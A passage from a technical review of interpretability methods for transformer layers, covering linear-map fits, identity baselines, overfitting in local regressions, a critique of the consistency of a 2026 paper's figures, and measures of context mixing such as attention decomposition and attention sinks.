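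The penalty $\lambda$ should be chosen without using the test documents. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), which replaces blocks in models for tabular data, sets aside 25% of the fitting data to choose $\lambda$ and then refits on all of it. The choice may not matter much when data are plentiful. In the experiment by Shopkhoev and colleagues, raising the penalty from 0 to 1,000 lowered perplexity only from 21.2 to 20.8.

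Reduced-rank regression fits a low-rank map by applying the full linear map to the fitting states, finding the directions in which the predictions are largest, and projecting the predictions onto them. Yoo uses a shortcut, keeping only the largest singular values of the full map. These values measure how much the map stretches a vector in each direction, including directions in which real states hardly vary. Whipp prefers reduced-rank regression because a few outlier coordinates dominate the singular values of the fitted matrix.

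### Scoring the update, not the state

The best-known study of linear fits shows why the choice of target matters. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted one global linear map between successive layers in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the states before and after a layer, with the means subtracted. Dividing each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Their linearity score is

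$$\text{linearity}=1-\min_A\|\tilde XA-\tilde Y\|_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of squared errors under the best possible matrix $A$. The score is 1 if the next state is an exact linear function of the current one. They found scores of about 0.99, and close to 1 in every model they tested.

The scores fell considerably when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming state and scored the update alone. They attribute much of the original result to each block's output being small compared with the stream it joins. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If updates are at right angles to the incoming states and a tenth as long as the next states, predicting the next state as a multiple of the incoming state gives a score of $1-0.1^2=0.99$, even if the update is completely unpredictable.

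The formula also fits $A$ to the same tokens it scores, and the paper describes no held-out text. If there were no more tokens than dimensions, the score would be 1 for almost any data.

Razzhigaev and colleagues then removed the most linear layers one after another and found that removing a few did little harm. Perplexity rose less when they replaced the layers with linear maps trained to reproduce the original states. Since the maps received extra training, the improvement doesn't show how linear the layers were originally. The selection also favours layers with short updates, and a model may tolerate losing these layers just because their updates are short.

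They also found that linearity gradually fell during pretraining in all the models they examined, and rose during fine-tuning in all seven models and on all four tasks. These two trends may not concern the same quantity. The fine-tuning figures are for the update alone, while the pretraining figures are for the "main stream", a term the paper uses once for states that exclude the incoming state and once for states that include it. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest, which an average score hides.

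The remedy is to compare every fit with the identity map, which predicts that the layer does nothing. Suppose the next state has length 10 and the update has length 3. The identity map's remainder is then the whole update, so its relative error is $3/10=0.30$. An error of 0.28 may sound respectable for a fitted map, but it is barely better than doing nothing:

| Relative error for the next state | Remainder length ÷ update length | Share of the update's squared length explained |
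|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (identity map) | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.28 | 0.93 | 13% |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 99% |

Over a whole test set, the corresponding score is

$$R^2_\Delta=1-\frac{\sum_i\|h'_i-T(h_i)\|^2}{\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

This score is 0 for the identity map and negative for any map that fits worse. Replacing $\Delta_i$ in the denominator with $\Delta_i-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean update in the fitting documents, compares the map with a constant update rather than with the identity map.

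*Jump to Conclusions* already included the identity baseline in 2023. Its linear maps, many of which skipped several layers, predicted later states better than the identity map throughout GPT-2 and BERT. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most pairs of layers. Linear maps can therefore capture real changes to the state, but the linearity score can't show how much of the change they capture.

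Later work measured how well linear maps predict the update itself. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that they explained about 95% of the update's squared length in every block of GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, the share rose from 17% in the first block to 58% in the middle and 93% in the last. The 58% is hard to interpret because Salfati fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions and seems to have scored them on the same tokens. If so, the maps could have explained up to about half of the squared length just by fitting noise, though the ridge penalty would have reduced this.

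The result for Mistral's last block is more convincing. When Salfati replaced the block with a linear map, perplexity on held-out text rose by 1.71. Skipping only the block's MLP raised it by 3.05, and replacing that MLP's output with its average raised it by 4.51. So the linear map did better than both baselines, even though it also replaced the attention. But replacing five blocks with linear maps raised perplexity by 151, partly because each replacement changed the states that the next map received.

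A small linear error for a token also does not mean that its state contains little context. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured each token's error under the global linear map in 13 models and trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's states. Tokens that allowed better reconstruction tended to have smaller linear errors, with correlations from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B. These errors are again distances from the next state, so tokens with short updates automatically get small errors, which may explain part of the correlation.

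Massive activations or rogue dimensions can still dominate the sums when the map is scored on the update. Whipp found a GPT-2 MLP in which a linear map explained 99.6% of the total output variance but only 16% of the median coordinate's variance, because almost all the variance lay in one direction. A report should therefore give the median scores across tokens and across coordinates alongside the pooled score.

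### Local fits that reproduce their own data

Fitting a separate linear map around each token usually means having far fewer neighbours than dimensions. Let the columns of $H$ be the states of $k$ neighbours, and the columns of $H'$ their next states. If $k$ is at most $d$ and the columns of $H$ are linearly independent, many matrices fit the data perfectly. Standard software returns the smallest of them:

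$$A=H'(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$$

Multiplying by $H$ gives

$$AH=H'(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top H=H'$$

The map thus reproduces every neighbour's next state exactly. It would do the same if the next states were shuffled among the neighbours or replaced with random numbers. If the token under test is one of the neighbours, its remainder is zero and its prediction cosine is 1, whatever the layer does. It is easy to include that token by mistake, because a search for the states most similar to a given one returns that state first unless the code excludes it.

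An exception is the first layer of models that don't add a position vector to the embedding. All occurrences of a token enter that layer with identical states, so the columns of $H$ are often not independent, and the map can at best predict the average next state of those occurrences.

When the map overfits in this way, the fitting error is zero, up to rounding, for every $k$ up to $d$, but the error on new tokens is much larger. A quick check is to shuffle the neighbours' next states and fit again, since a fit that captures a real relationship should get much worse. The problem can be avoided by leaving the test token out of its own neighbourhood and using either a ridge penalty or a narrower class of maps. A diagonal map, for example, estimates each coefficient from $k$ numbers, so it can't fit them all. Another option is to reduce the neighbours' states to their ten or so leading principal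 components before fitting. Any local linear map should beat the baseline of simply averaging the neighbours' updates.

The same formula limits the rank of the map $A$ to $k$, because every output of $A$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ columns of $H'$. With Yoo's default of 64 neighbours, truncating the map to rank 64 therefore changes nothing. The map's outputs span at most 64 dimensions however the layer behaves, so their low dimension is not evidence that the layer's updates are low-dimensional.

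The rank limit can also make a map less accurate than the identity map. A map fitted to next states discards any part of the incoming state outside the span of the neighbours' states, although the residual stream carries that part forward. Suppose again that the state has length 10 and the update has length 3, and that the discarded part has length 4. Even if the map gets everything else right, its relative error is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the identity map.

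Comparing the local map with the identity map on new tokens, and plotting the local map's rank against $k$, can reveal this problem. If the rank rises in step with $k$, it reflects the number of neighbours rather than the layer. Fitting only the update $Bh$, so that $T(h)=h+Bh$, keeps the discarded part of $h$, because the rank limit then applies only to $B$.

### A remainder that is uncorrelated by construction

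A remainder that points away from the tokenwise update looks like a separate component of the layer's computation. For a linear fit, it is partly a consequence of least squares. Write $u_i=T(h_i)-h_i$ for the tokenwise update, where $T$ is an unconstrained linear map. Multiplying every $u_i$ by the same number $c$ gives predictions $h_i+cu_i$, and these also come from a linear map. Since $T$ is the best linear map for the fitting sample, the squared error

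$$\sum_i\|\Delta_i-c\,u_i\|^2$$

must be smallest at $c=1$. Its derivative there is therefore zero, which gives

$$\sum_iu_i\cdot(\Delta_i-u_i)=\sum_iu_i\cdot r_i=0$$

Over the fitting sample, the products of the remainder and the tokenwise update sum to exactly zero for any layer. If the map includes an offset, the remainder also averages zero, so the two are uncorrelated. The same argument applies to diagonal maps without sign constraints and to low-rank maps fitted to the update.

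The squared lengths then add up:

$$\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2=\sum_i\|u_i\|^2+\sum_i\|r_i\|^2$$

It follows that the cosine between true and predicted updates, computed over all fitting tokens together, is the square root of $R^2_\Delta$. A map that explains 90% of the squared length has a pooled cosine of 0.95 with the update, and its remainder is at right angles to its predictions on average, so these three findings count as a single result.

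Individual tokens can still have remainders at any angle, and absolute cosines don't cancel when averaged. But an average signed product of zero on the fitting tokens only indicates that the solver worked, since it would also be zero for randomly shuffled updates.

On new documents the average is informative, because nothing forces it to be zero. A positive average means the predicted updates are too short. A negative one means they are too long, which happens with overfitting. To argue that the remainder is a distinct component, a researcher should compute its angles on new documents and compare them with the angles obtained by fitting the same kind of map to shuffled updates.

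### Neighbours from the same text

Nearest-neighbour fits are especially affected when the fitting and test tokens come from the same documents. In a long article about a flood, the closest match to the state at "river" may be the state at "river" two sentences earlier. Attention at both positions can draw on many of the same words, so the two updates are likely to contain similar information from them. A local map fitted to the earlier token can then predict part of the later token's cross-token effect. Although the map takes only one state as input, its fitted matrix contains information about the article's context.

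A researcher can detect this by recording how many of each token's neighbours come from its own document, then excluding those neighbours and refitting the map. If the error rises sharply, the map may have relied on shared context. The main results should use only neighbours from other documents, with passages nearly duplicated across documents removed first.

Excluding neighbours from the same document can raise the error even without leakage, because the remaining neighbours are usually less similar to the test state, which makes any local fit less accurate. A fairer comparison matches each neighbour from the same document with one from another document at about the same distance from the test state. If the neighbours from the same document still give better predictions, the difference probably comes from shared context.

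## The April 2026 finding and whether its numbers fit together

Yoo claims that the tokenwise update is almost parallel to the full layer update, and that the remainder is "geometrically distinct" from the tokenwise update and more than a small correction to it. Both claims depend on how long the remainder is compared with the update, and the errors that Yoo reports look too large to be consistent with the cosines.

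### Seven small models

Yoo measured DistilGPT2 (a compressed, six-layer version of GPT-2), the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, and the Mamba models with 130 million and 370 million. The Pythia models use the parallel layout and Mamba has no attention, so DistilGPT2 is the only serial transformer of the seven. One small serial model is weak evidence that the results hold for current models, most of which are serial and far larger.

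The texts came from the validation split of WikiText-103, cut or padded to 192 tokens. Yoo sampled eight positions per text and recorded the states before and after each layer. With 2,000 fitting texts and 500 test texts, that should give 20,000 pairs of states per layer, but Yoo reports about 17,000, probably because some texts, such as section headings, have fewer than eight tokens before padding. Short texts also make first positions, which behave unusually, more common in the sample.

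For each reference state, Yoo found the 64 most similar states by cosine similarity (about 0.4% of the fitting sample) and used least squares to fit a map from these states to their next states. The main families were diagonal maps with non-negative coefficients, low-rank maps of rank 4 to 64, and orthogonal maps. For comparison, Yoo fitted one diagonal map to all tokens at once and trained small MLPs. In a separate test, Yoo replaced the true next state with the prediction and measured how much the model's output changed.

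### What Yoo found

The absolute cosine between the full update and the tokenwise update was close to 1 across the models. The remainder was much less aligned with the tokenwise update, often at an angle of more than 60 degrees.

Yoo also measured how much of the squared length of the full update and of the remainder lies in the span of each fitted map's top 1, 4 and 8 left singular vectors. The share was much smaller for the remainder. For comparison, a random direction would have 1.6% of its squared length in the span of 8 vectors in Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and 0.4% in Pythia-1.4B (2,048 dimensions). If the fitted map is diagonal, its top singular vectors are the coordinates with the largest coefficients.

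The relative errors, which compare the remainder with the next state, were less impressive. Yoo distinguishes regimes by the size of the error:

| Regime | Linear maps | Small MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| High error | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The MLPs did worse than the linear maps in two of the three regimes. A large enough MLP can approximate any linear map arbitrarily closely, so the MLPs' errors must partly reflect their size or training. The difference between the MLP and linear errors is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear a layer is.

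Errors varied with depth. Diagonal maps worked better in some models and low-rank maps in others, which Yoo takes as a sign that the geometry of the tokenwise part depends on the model. Both Mamba models showed a pattern similar to that of the transformers, so Yoo concludes that the pattern isn't specific to attention.

These errors also depend on update length, so two equally predictable layers can fall into different regimes because one writes longer updates.

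### Any small remainder produces this geometry

The full update is the sum of the tokenwise update $u$ and the remainder, $\Delta=u+r$, so the three vectors form a triangle. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and $u$, and $\varphi$ the angle between $r$ and $u$. Since $u$ has no component at right angles to itself, $\Delta$ and $r$ must have the same component in that direction:

$$\|\Delta\|\sin\theta=\|r\|\sin\varphi$$

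Yoo's main cosine is therefore

$$|\cos\theta|=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\|r\|}{\|\Delta\|}\right)^2\sin^2\varphi}$$

This is exact for every token, whatever the model, layer or map. The table shows the resulting cosine for several remainders.

| Remainder length ÷ update length | Remainder at 90° to the tokenwise update | At 60° | At 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
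| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.901 | 0.968 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.721 | 0.917 |

If the remainder is a quarter as long as the update, the cosine is at least 0.968 whichever way the remainder points, so the remainder could be pure noise. In a wide model, noise is nearly at right angles to any given vector, so the angle would easily exceed 60 degrees, and almost none of the noise would lie in the span of eight singular vectors. A small, random remainder would therefore reproduce all three of Yoo's geometric findings.

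So the geometry is not evidence that the remainder is a separate kind of computation. Small errors in a high-dimensional prediction normally point in a different direction, and the remainder could still be a mere correction, although Yoo argues that its direction rules this out. The agreement between Mamba and the transformers adds little, because the formula would give the same pattern in any network where the maps left a small remainder.

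If a simple map left a small remainder, that would still be an interesting fact about the layer. The relative errors determine whether Yoo's maps did so.

### The errors require very long updates

Dividing the triangle equation by the length of the next state gives the update length that a given cosine, angle and relative error imply:

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|h'\|}=\frac{\|r\|}{\|h'\|}\cdot\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta}$$

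If the cosine is 0.97, $\sin\theta$ is 0.243, so a remainder perpendicular to the tokenwise update must be 0.243 times as long as the full update. A higher cosine would make it shorter. For the relative error to be 0.41, slightly below Yoo's middle figure for linear maps, the update would have to be $0.41/0.243\approx1.7$ times as long as the next state.

The same calculation for Yoo's three linear errors, again with a perpendicular remainder, gives these update lengths as multiples of the next state's length:

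| Relative error | Cosine 0.95 | Cosine 0.97 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| 0.43 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 3.05 |
| 0.62 | 1.99 | 2.55 | 4.40 |

If the remainder is at 60 degrees, every figure is 13% lower. Using absolute cosines does not change the figures, because reversing a vector leaves the sine of the angle the same.

An update can be longer than the state it produces only if it cancels much of the incoming state. The part of the update at right angles to the incoming state carries over unchanged into the next state, so it can't be longer than the next state. If the update is 1.7 times as long as the next state, the sine of the angle between the update and the incoming state is at most $1/1.7\approx0.59$. The cosine of that angle, the state cosine, must then be −0.81 or lower, since a positive cosine would make the next state longer than the update.

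Such a layer would also have to shorten the state by at least 27% or turn it by more than 90 degrees. Yoo's diagonal maps can't reproduce a large turn because, with non-negative coefficients, their prediction is never more than 90 degrees from the incoming state. If the true next state had a cosine of −0.6 with the incoming one, the relative error would be at least 0.6 even with the best fit. For these maps, a relative error of 0.41 and an update 1.7 times as long as the next state can occur together only if the layer shortens the state.

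### How long updates are in practice

Layers usually lengthen the hidden state. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grows by a factor of 1.11 per layer in GPT-2 small, 1.08 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.33 in Qwen3-8B-Base. If the state grows by 11%, an update 1.7 times as long as the next state would give the cosine of −0.6 in the example above, so the average layer would have to nearly reverse the state's direction.

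Gahtan and colleagues divided the length of each update by the length of the next state and averaged this ratio over layers. The average was 0.54 in Pythia-160M, 0.50 in OLMo-2-1B, 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. They averaged the states over all tokens in a text before measuring, which cancels some of the differences between tokens. If updates differ more between tokens than states do, the ratio for single tokens is higher than these figures.

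If the ratio is 0.54, the cosine is 0.97 and the remainder is perpendicular, the relative error should be about 0.13. Yoo's middle linear error is more than three times that, and the high one is more than four times.

The direction of the updates also limits their length, so averaging over tokens can't explain the whole gap. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) measured the state cosine on short stories about family relations, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens. In most of the models tested, including GPT-2 and Pythia, updates were close to orthogonal to the state in the middle layers and pointed increasingly along it in later ones. An update that is orthogonal to the incoming state, or points partly along it, is always shorter than the next state. If the cosine in such a layer is 0.97 and the remainder is at least 60 degrees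 from the tokenwise update, the relative error is at most $0.243/0.866\approx0.28$. Only one of Yoo's three linear figures, 0.18, is below that limit.

Curth and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers and the final layer out of their plots because the much longer updates there would hide the differences elsewhere. That excludes 7 layers in a 24-layer model such as Pythia-1.4B, and would exclude 2 or 3 in Pythia-70M and DistilGPT2, which have 6 layers each. A few exceptional layers could therefore affect an average over layers much more in Yoo's smallest models than in the larger ones.

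### Layers where the figures could agree

The first layer may write far more than it receives, but that alone would not produce a ratio of 1.7. If the embedding is very short, the next state is almost the same as the update and the ratio is close to 1. To reach 1.7, the embedding would need to be at least 41% as long as the update and point almost directly against it. Csordás and colleagues found a state cosine near zero in the first layer of Llama 3.1 70B, which does not suggest such opposition, although small models may differ.

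A late layer that removes massive activations is more promising. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), late blocks cancel these activations by adding their inverse. At the affected tokens, the late update is many times longer than the state that remains. Gahtan and colleagues found that in the four Pythia models Yoo used, the state at the first position peaked at 10 to 42 times the length of the states at other positions.

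These tokens are rare, however. Suppose one token in 192 is affected, and a single layer shrinks that token's state from 42 times the normal length to the normal length. A map that predicted no change would have a relative error of about 41 at that token, which would add roughly 0.21 to the layer's average, enough to matter. Yoo's local maps probably do much better, because first-position states are nearly the same in every text and a sample of 16,000 tokens should contain about 80 of them, enough to supply all 64 neighbours. If the maps' error were 5% of the update, the token would add only 0.01 to the average.

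Leaving out the first position may not remove the effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the token with the largest values is not always the first, and that its position can change when the same model is trained with a new random seed. In the fully trained Pythia-410M, the leading coordinates at that token are about 17 times as large as the next largest. Where a layer writes or cancels such values, a map that predicts those few coordinates correctly will have a cosine near 1 at that token, even if it predicts the rest badly.

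The last layer's updates could appear long only because of how the software reports states. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Yoo used, returns these models' final hidden state after the final layer normalisation, which follows the last layer. Subtracting the previous state from it therefore includes the normalisation in the last layer's update. If the normalised state points the same way as the previous state but is 2.7 times shorter, the apparent update is 1.7 times as long as the normalised state. A perpendicular remainder with a relative error of 0.41 then gives the required cosine of 0.97.

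Yoo doesn't say how the paper handles the final normalisation. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, a study of how GPT-2's hidden states move through the layers, explicitly leaves it out. Including it would affect only one layer per model, so it can't explain large errors in the middle of the stack. It could noticeably change an average over the 6 layers of Pythia-70M, but would have much less effect on an average over the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B.

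### Other ways to reconcile them

The cosines and errors may not describe the same maps or the same layers. The triangle equation holds only when both numbers come from the same map and the same token. If, for example, the cosines came from local low-rank maps and the errors from a diagonal map, the two would not have to agree. Reporting the cosine and the error for each layer and each type of map would remove this doubt.

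Averaging over tokens does not by itself reconcile the cosine with the error. If the cosines average 0.97, the average of $\sin\theta$ is at most 0.243, and it is lower when some tokens fit much better than others. The average error can be 0.41 only if the badly predicted tokens have unusually long updates, or if their remainders are close to the tokenwise direction.

The last possibility is worth considering because if "many" remainders are beyond 60 degrees, others could still be at small angles. If an update is 0.54 times as long as the next state, the relative error is 0.41 and the cosine is 0.97, the remainder would lie within 19 degrees of the line along the tokenwise update. The map would then get the update's direction right, but its predicted update would be either a quarter as long as the true one or about 70% too long.

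That would make the numbers consistent, but it would contradict Yoo's second claim, because the largest remainders would be corrections along the tokenwise direction and only the smaller ones would point in other directions. Plotting predicted against true update length is the simplest way to check.

Low-rank maps don't easily explain the large errors, because when they discard part of the incoming state, the cosine falls too. Suppose the update is half as long as the next state, and the map's only error is losing a part of the incoming state that is 0.41 times as long as the next state and perpendicular to the update. The relative error is then 0.41, and the cosine between the full and tokenwise updates is only 0.77.

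Assuming the errors are relative to the update instead of the next state does not reconcile the numbers either. A perpendicular remainder would then give cosines of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.78 in the three regimes, and only the first is close to 1.

### Missing controls

In describing the local fit, Yoo doesn't say that the reference state, or anchor, is excluded from its own neighbourhood. If the anchors are test tokens and all the neighbours come from fitting texts, an anchor can't be its own neighbour.

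The nonzero errors don't show whether Yoo left the anchor out, because diagonal and lower-rank maps would leave some error even with the anchor included. A rank-64 map would reproduce the anchor exactly, so a clearly nonzero error at rank 64 in a middle layer would indicate that Yoo left it out.

Yoo varied the rank in Pythia-70M, found that the error fell as the rank rose, and interprets this as low-dimensional structure that is not strictly diagonal. But the error on the neighbours used in the fit would fall with rank for any data, so only the error on tokens outside the fit can show how many dimensions the layer needs.

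Yoo also doesn't report an identity baseline or a constant-vector baseline. The closest thing to an identity baseline is the single diagonal map fitted to all tokens, which becomes the identity when every coefficient is 1. The identity map's squared error on the fitting tokens must be at least as large as the diagonal map's, but we can't tell from this how large it is.

Gahtan and colleagues' ratios allow a rough estimate of how much of the update a linear map explains. In a layer where the update is 0.54 times as long as the next state, predicting no change (the identity map) gives a relative error of 0.54. A linear map with an error of 0.18 would then explain 89% of the update's squared length, and one with an error of 0.43 would explain 37%. An error of 0.62 would be worse than predicting no change, but this last comparison is likely to be too harsh, because layers in the high-error regime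 probably have longer updates.

The identity baseline matters even more in deeper models. By the same ratios, predicting no change for Qwen3.5-27B would give a relative error of about 0.18, as low as Yoo's best linear figure.

### The author's caveats and a follow-up

According to Yoo, the remainder may come from cross-token effects, from nonlinear effects that the chosen maps can't represent, or from other structure. Yoo calls the remainder a "function-class-dependent probe" and warns that a more flexible map may absorb what a simpler one leaves over, so what Yoo calls "interaction" always depends on which maps are allowed. Yoo also warns that a more accurate map need not give a more informative remainder, because the size of that remainder may be less closely related to changes in the model's output.

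These caveats are hard to reconcile with the paper's stronger conclusions. If the remainder changes with the function class, its angle and length depend on the map as well as the layer, so the measurements can't establish that it is a "distinct component of the transformation". Yoo proposes to divide the remainder further in future work, by whether it lies inside or outside the local map's subspace and by which kinds of context it depends on.

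*On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models*, a follow-up at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines context by applying the same kind of decomposition to Pythia, LLaMA and Mamba models with 160 million to 70 billion parameters. In its experiments, the target token and sentence structure stay fixed while other words change. The resulting differences are more concentrated in the remainder than in the full update.

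The follow-up extends the work to much larger models, including serial transformers. It also changes the context deliberately, which gives better evidence about the remainder than measuring the remainder's angle. But it doesn't explain how the April figures can include both a cosine near 1 and a relative error of 0.43, because a remainder can carry information about context whether it is 10% or 80% as long as the update.

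### What survives

The numbers fit together best in the low-error regime. A relative error of 0.18 with a cosine between 0.95 and 0.97 implies updates about 0.5 to 0.74 times as long as the next state, depending on the angle of the remainder. Those lengths are plausible for small models. If the figures do belong together, the linear maps captured at least 87% of the squared length of a typical update in those layers. It is unknown how much of that a constant vector would also capture.

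For the other two regimes, a cosine near 1 may still be correct, but it doesn't yet show that the maps predict the update well. Either the updates are exceptionally long, or the maps get their length wrong, or the cosines and errors describe different maps or layers. Recording the lengths of the next state, the full update, the tokenwise update and the remainder for each token would show which explanation is right. These four lengths determine all the angles and ratios in the triangle, and a script that already computes Yoo's measures could save them with only a few more lines.

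## Measuring what comes from other tokens

The remainder can be large because the layer used information from other tokens, or because the tokenwise map was too simple to approximate what the layer did with one token. The length and angle of the remainder don't show which. To find out, a researcher has to examine the attention step, or change the other tokens and run the layer again.

Researchers have split attention's output into one term per token, compared that output with the token's own contribution, differentiated the update with respect to other tokens' states, and changed the words around a fixed word. These four approaches measure different things, so one can give a low figure where another gives a high one.

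### Splitting attention's output by token

Attention adds up one vector for each token it reads, so its output splits exactly into an own-token part and a part from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, used this to study BERT and RoBERTa. These are masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words and can read the text on both sides. Their layers normalise after adding attention's output to the stream, so the vector that enters the normalisation is

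$$y_i=h_i+\sum_j t_{ij},\qquad t_{ij}=\sum_m \alpha^{(m)}_{ij}\,W^{(m)}_O\big(W^{(m)}_V h_j+b^{(m)}_V\big)$$

where $m$ runs over the heads and $b_V$ is a learned constant vector.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(y_i)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$, and adds a learned constant. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and all the terms share the same divisor. So the normalisation can act on each term separately:

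$$g(v)=\gamma\odot\frac{v-\text{mean}(v)}{s(y_i)}$$

Apart from the constant, the normalised output is the sum of an own-token part $o_i$ and a context part $c_i$:

$$o_i=g(h_i)+g(t_{ii}),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}g(t_{ij})$$

The *context-mixing ratio* compares their lengths:

$$r_i=\frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\|+\|o_i\|}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues computed this ratio on 992 Wikipedia samples and compared it with simpler versions that leave out some of the steps:

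| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vectors in attention's output | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the incoming state | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vectors in attention's output, plus the incoming state | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A ratio of 18.8% means the context part is about 23% as long as the own-token part. In BERT-base, the ratio for individual tokens ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

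Attention weights make the mixing look larger than it is because the vectors they multiply are often short. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that BERT-base's value and output matrices shrink a random input to 0.88 of its length on average. Heads also tend to put high weights on frequent tokens whose vectors are especially short. The learned scale $\gamma$ reduces attention's share slightly more.

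However, the bottom row of the table doesn't show whether an *update* is token-local, because $o_i$ includes the incoming state. Any layer with short updates will have a low ratio, even if everything it adds comes from other tokens. Scoring a tokenwise map on the next state instead of the update has the same problem. In the second row, which leaves out the incoming state, the context part of attention's output is more than five times as long as the own-token part. So BERT's attention changed each state only modestly, but most of what it added came from other tokens.

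The training task may also have lowered the ratio. Most of BERT's input tokens are not hidden, and its output at those positions only has to reproduce the input, which favours preserving the state. At hidden words, where BERT must make a prediction, the ratio in the middle and later layers was 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. Models that continue text must predict at every position, so the averages for BERT and RoBERTa may not apply to them. The ratio also depended on model size, from 37% in the tiny version of BERT to 15% in the large one.

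### From masked models to decoders

Decoders, the models that continue text, are easier to split in one respect, because they normalise each state before attention and so the terms have no shared divisor. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the split for decoders with RMSNorm, a common normalisation that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting their mean. With $M=W_OW_V$, a single head's output $a_i$ is the own-token term $\alpha_{ii}Mn_i$ plus a term $\alpha_{ij}Mn_j$ for each earlier token.

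The MLP is harder, because a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a function's slope along a straight path from zero to the actual input. Let $x_j$ be what token $j$ contributes to the input of one MLP neuron, $S$ the sum of these contributions and $\phi$ the activation function, with $\phi(0)=0$. Token $j$'s share of the neuron's output is then

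$$x_j\int_0^1\phi'(tS)\,dt=\frac{x_j}{S}\,\phi(S)$$

The method credits each token in proportion to its input to the neuron, and the shares add up to the neuron's output. But individual shares can be much larger than that output. If two tokens contribute 5 and −4, the common activation function GELU gives an output of about 0.84, which the method splits into 4.2 and −3.4.

The 2023 experiments included two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. They measured how much each component changed the map of which token influenced which, as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. In GPT-2, the MLP changed the map by 0.15 on average and normalisation by 0.38. The MLP therefore alters the relative influence of context words, although it reads only one position. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much of the update comes from other tokens in total.

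Csordás and colleagues measured the length of attention's output relative to the incoming state in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the stack, by more than the MLP's did, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop shows that later attention layers add less relative to the incoming state, but not whether their output is more token-local, because the measurement did not separate the token's own contribution from that of other tokens.

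The split has a more basic limitation. It shows what the output consists of, not how the output would change with different context. If the normalised state $n_j$ of another token changes by a small amount $\delta n_j$, and this changes its attention score by $\delta s$, the head's output changes by

$$\delta a_i=\alpha_{ij}M\,\delta n_j+\alpha_{ij}\,(Mn_j-a_i)\,\delta s$$

The first term is the change in what the head reads from each token, and the second is the change in how much it reads from each. The split omits the second term because it treats the attention weights as given. Even the own-token term $\alpha_{ii}Mn_i$ depends on context through the weight $\alpha_{ii}$.

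Some of the context part doesn't depend on context. Because the attention weights sum to one, the constant $b_V$ always adds the same vector to a head's output. But the 2021 formula divides that vector among the tokens according to their weights, and so assigns most of it to context. The 2023 version puts it in a separate constant term.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) comes closer to an experiment with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors to zero and measures how much another token's output changes after the whole block. This captures the MLP's response without integrated gradients. But the attention weights stay fixed, and zero is not a value vector that any real token would produce.

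### Attention sinks are almost constant

The context part also includes what the layer reads from attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in the middle and later layers of the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text placed an average of 56% of their attention on the first position. This figure hardly changed when they set the first token's embedding to zero but kept its position vector.

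Kiya and colleagues measured the share of attention heads whose average weight on the first position was above 0.3, using 64-token texts without the special start token that some models add. The share was 73% in Pythia-1B, 82% in Qwen2-7B and 93% in Llama-2-7B. In Mistral 7B it was 3% without the start token and 98% with it.

When a head reads from an attention sink, it takes a vector from another position, so the computation is cross-token. But that vector carries almost no information about the text.

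The first position can't attend to later tokens, so its state at every layer depends only on the first token. If every text begins with the same start token, that state is the same in every text, and so is the vector each head reads from it.

Without a start token, massive activations have nearly the same effect. Sun and colleagues reported that a state in LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 entries, can have one entry of roughly 2,600 while a typical entry is roughly 0.2. The root mean square of such a state is at least $2600/\sqrt{4096}\approx41$, so normalisation shrinks a typical entry to 0.005 or less. The vector that the heads read therefore retains almost nothing that distinguishes one first token from another.

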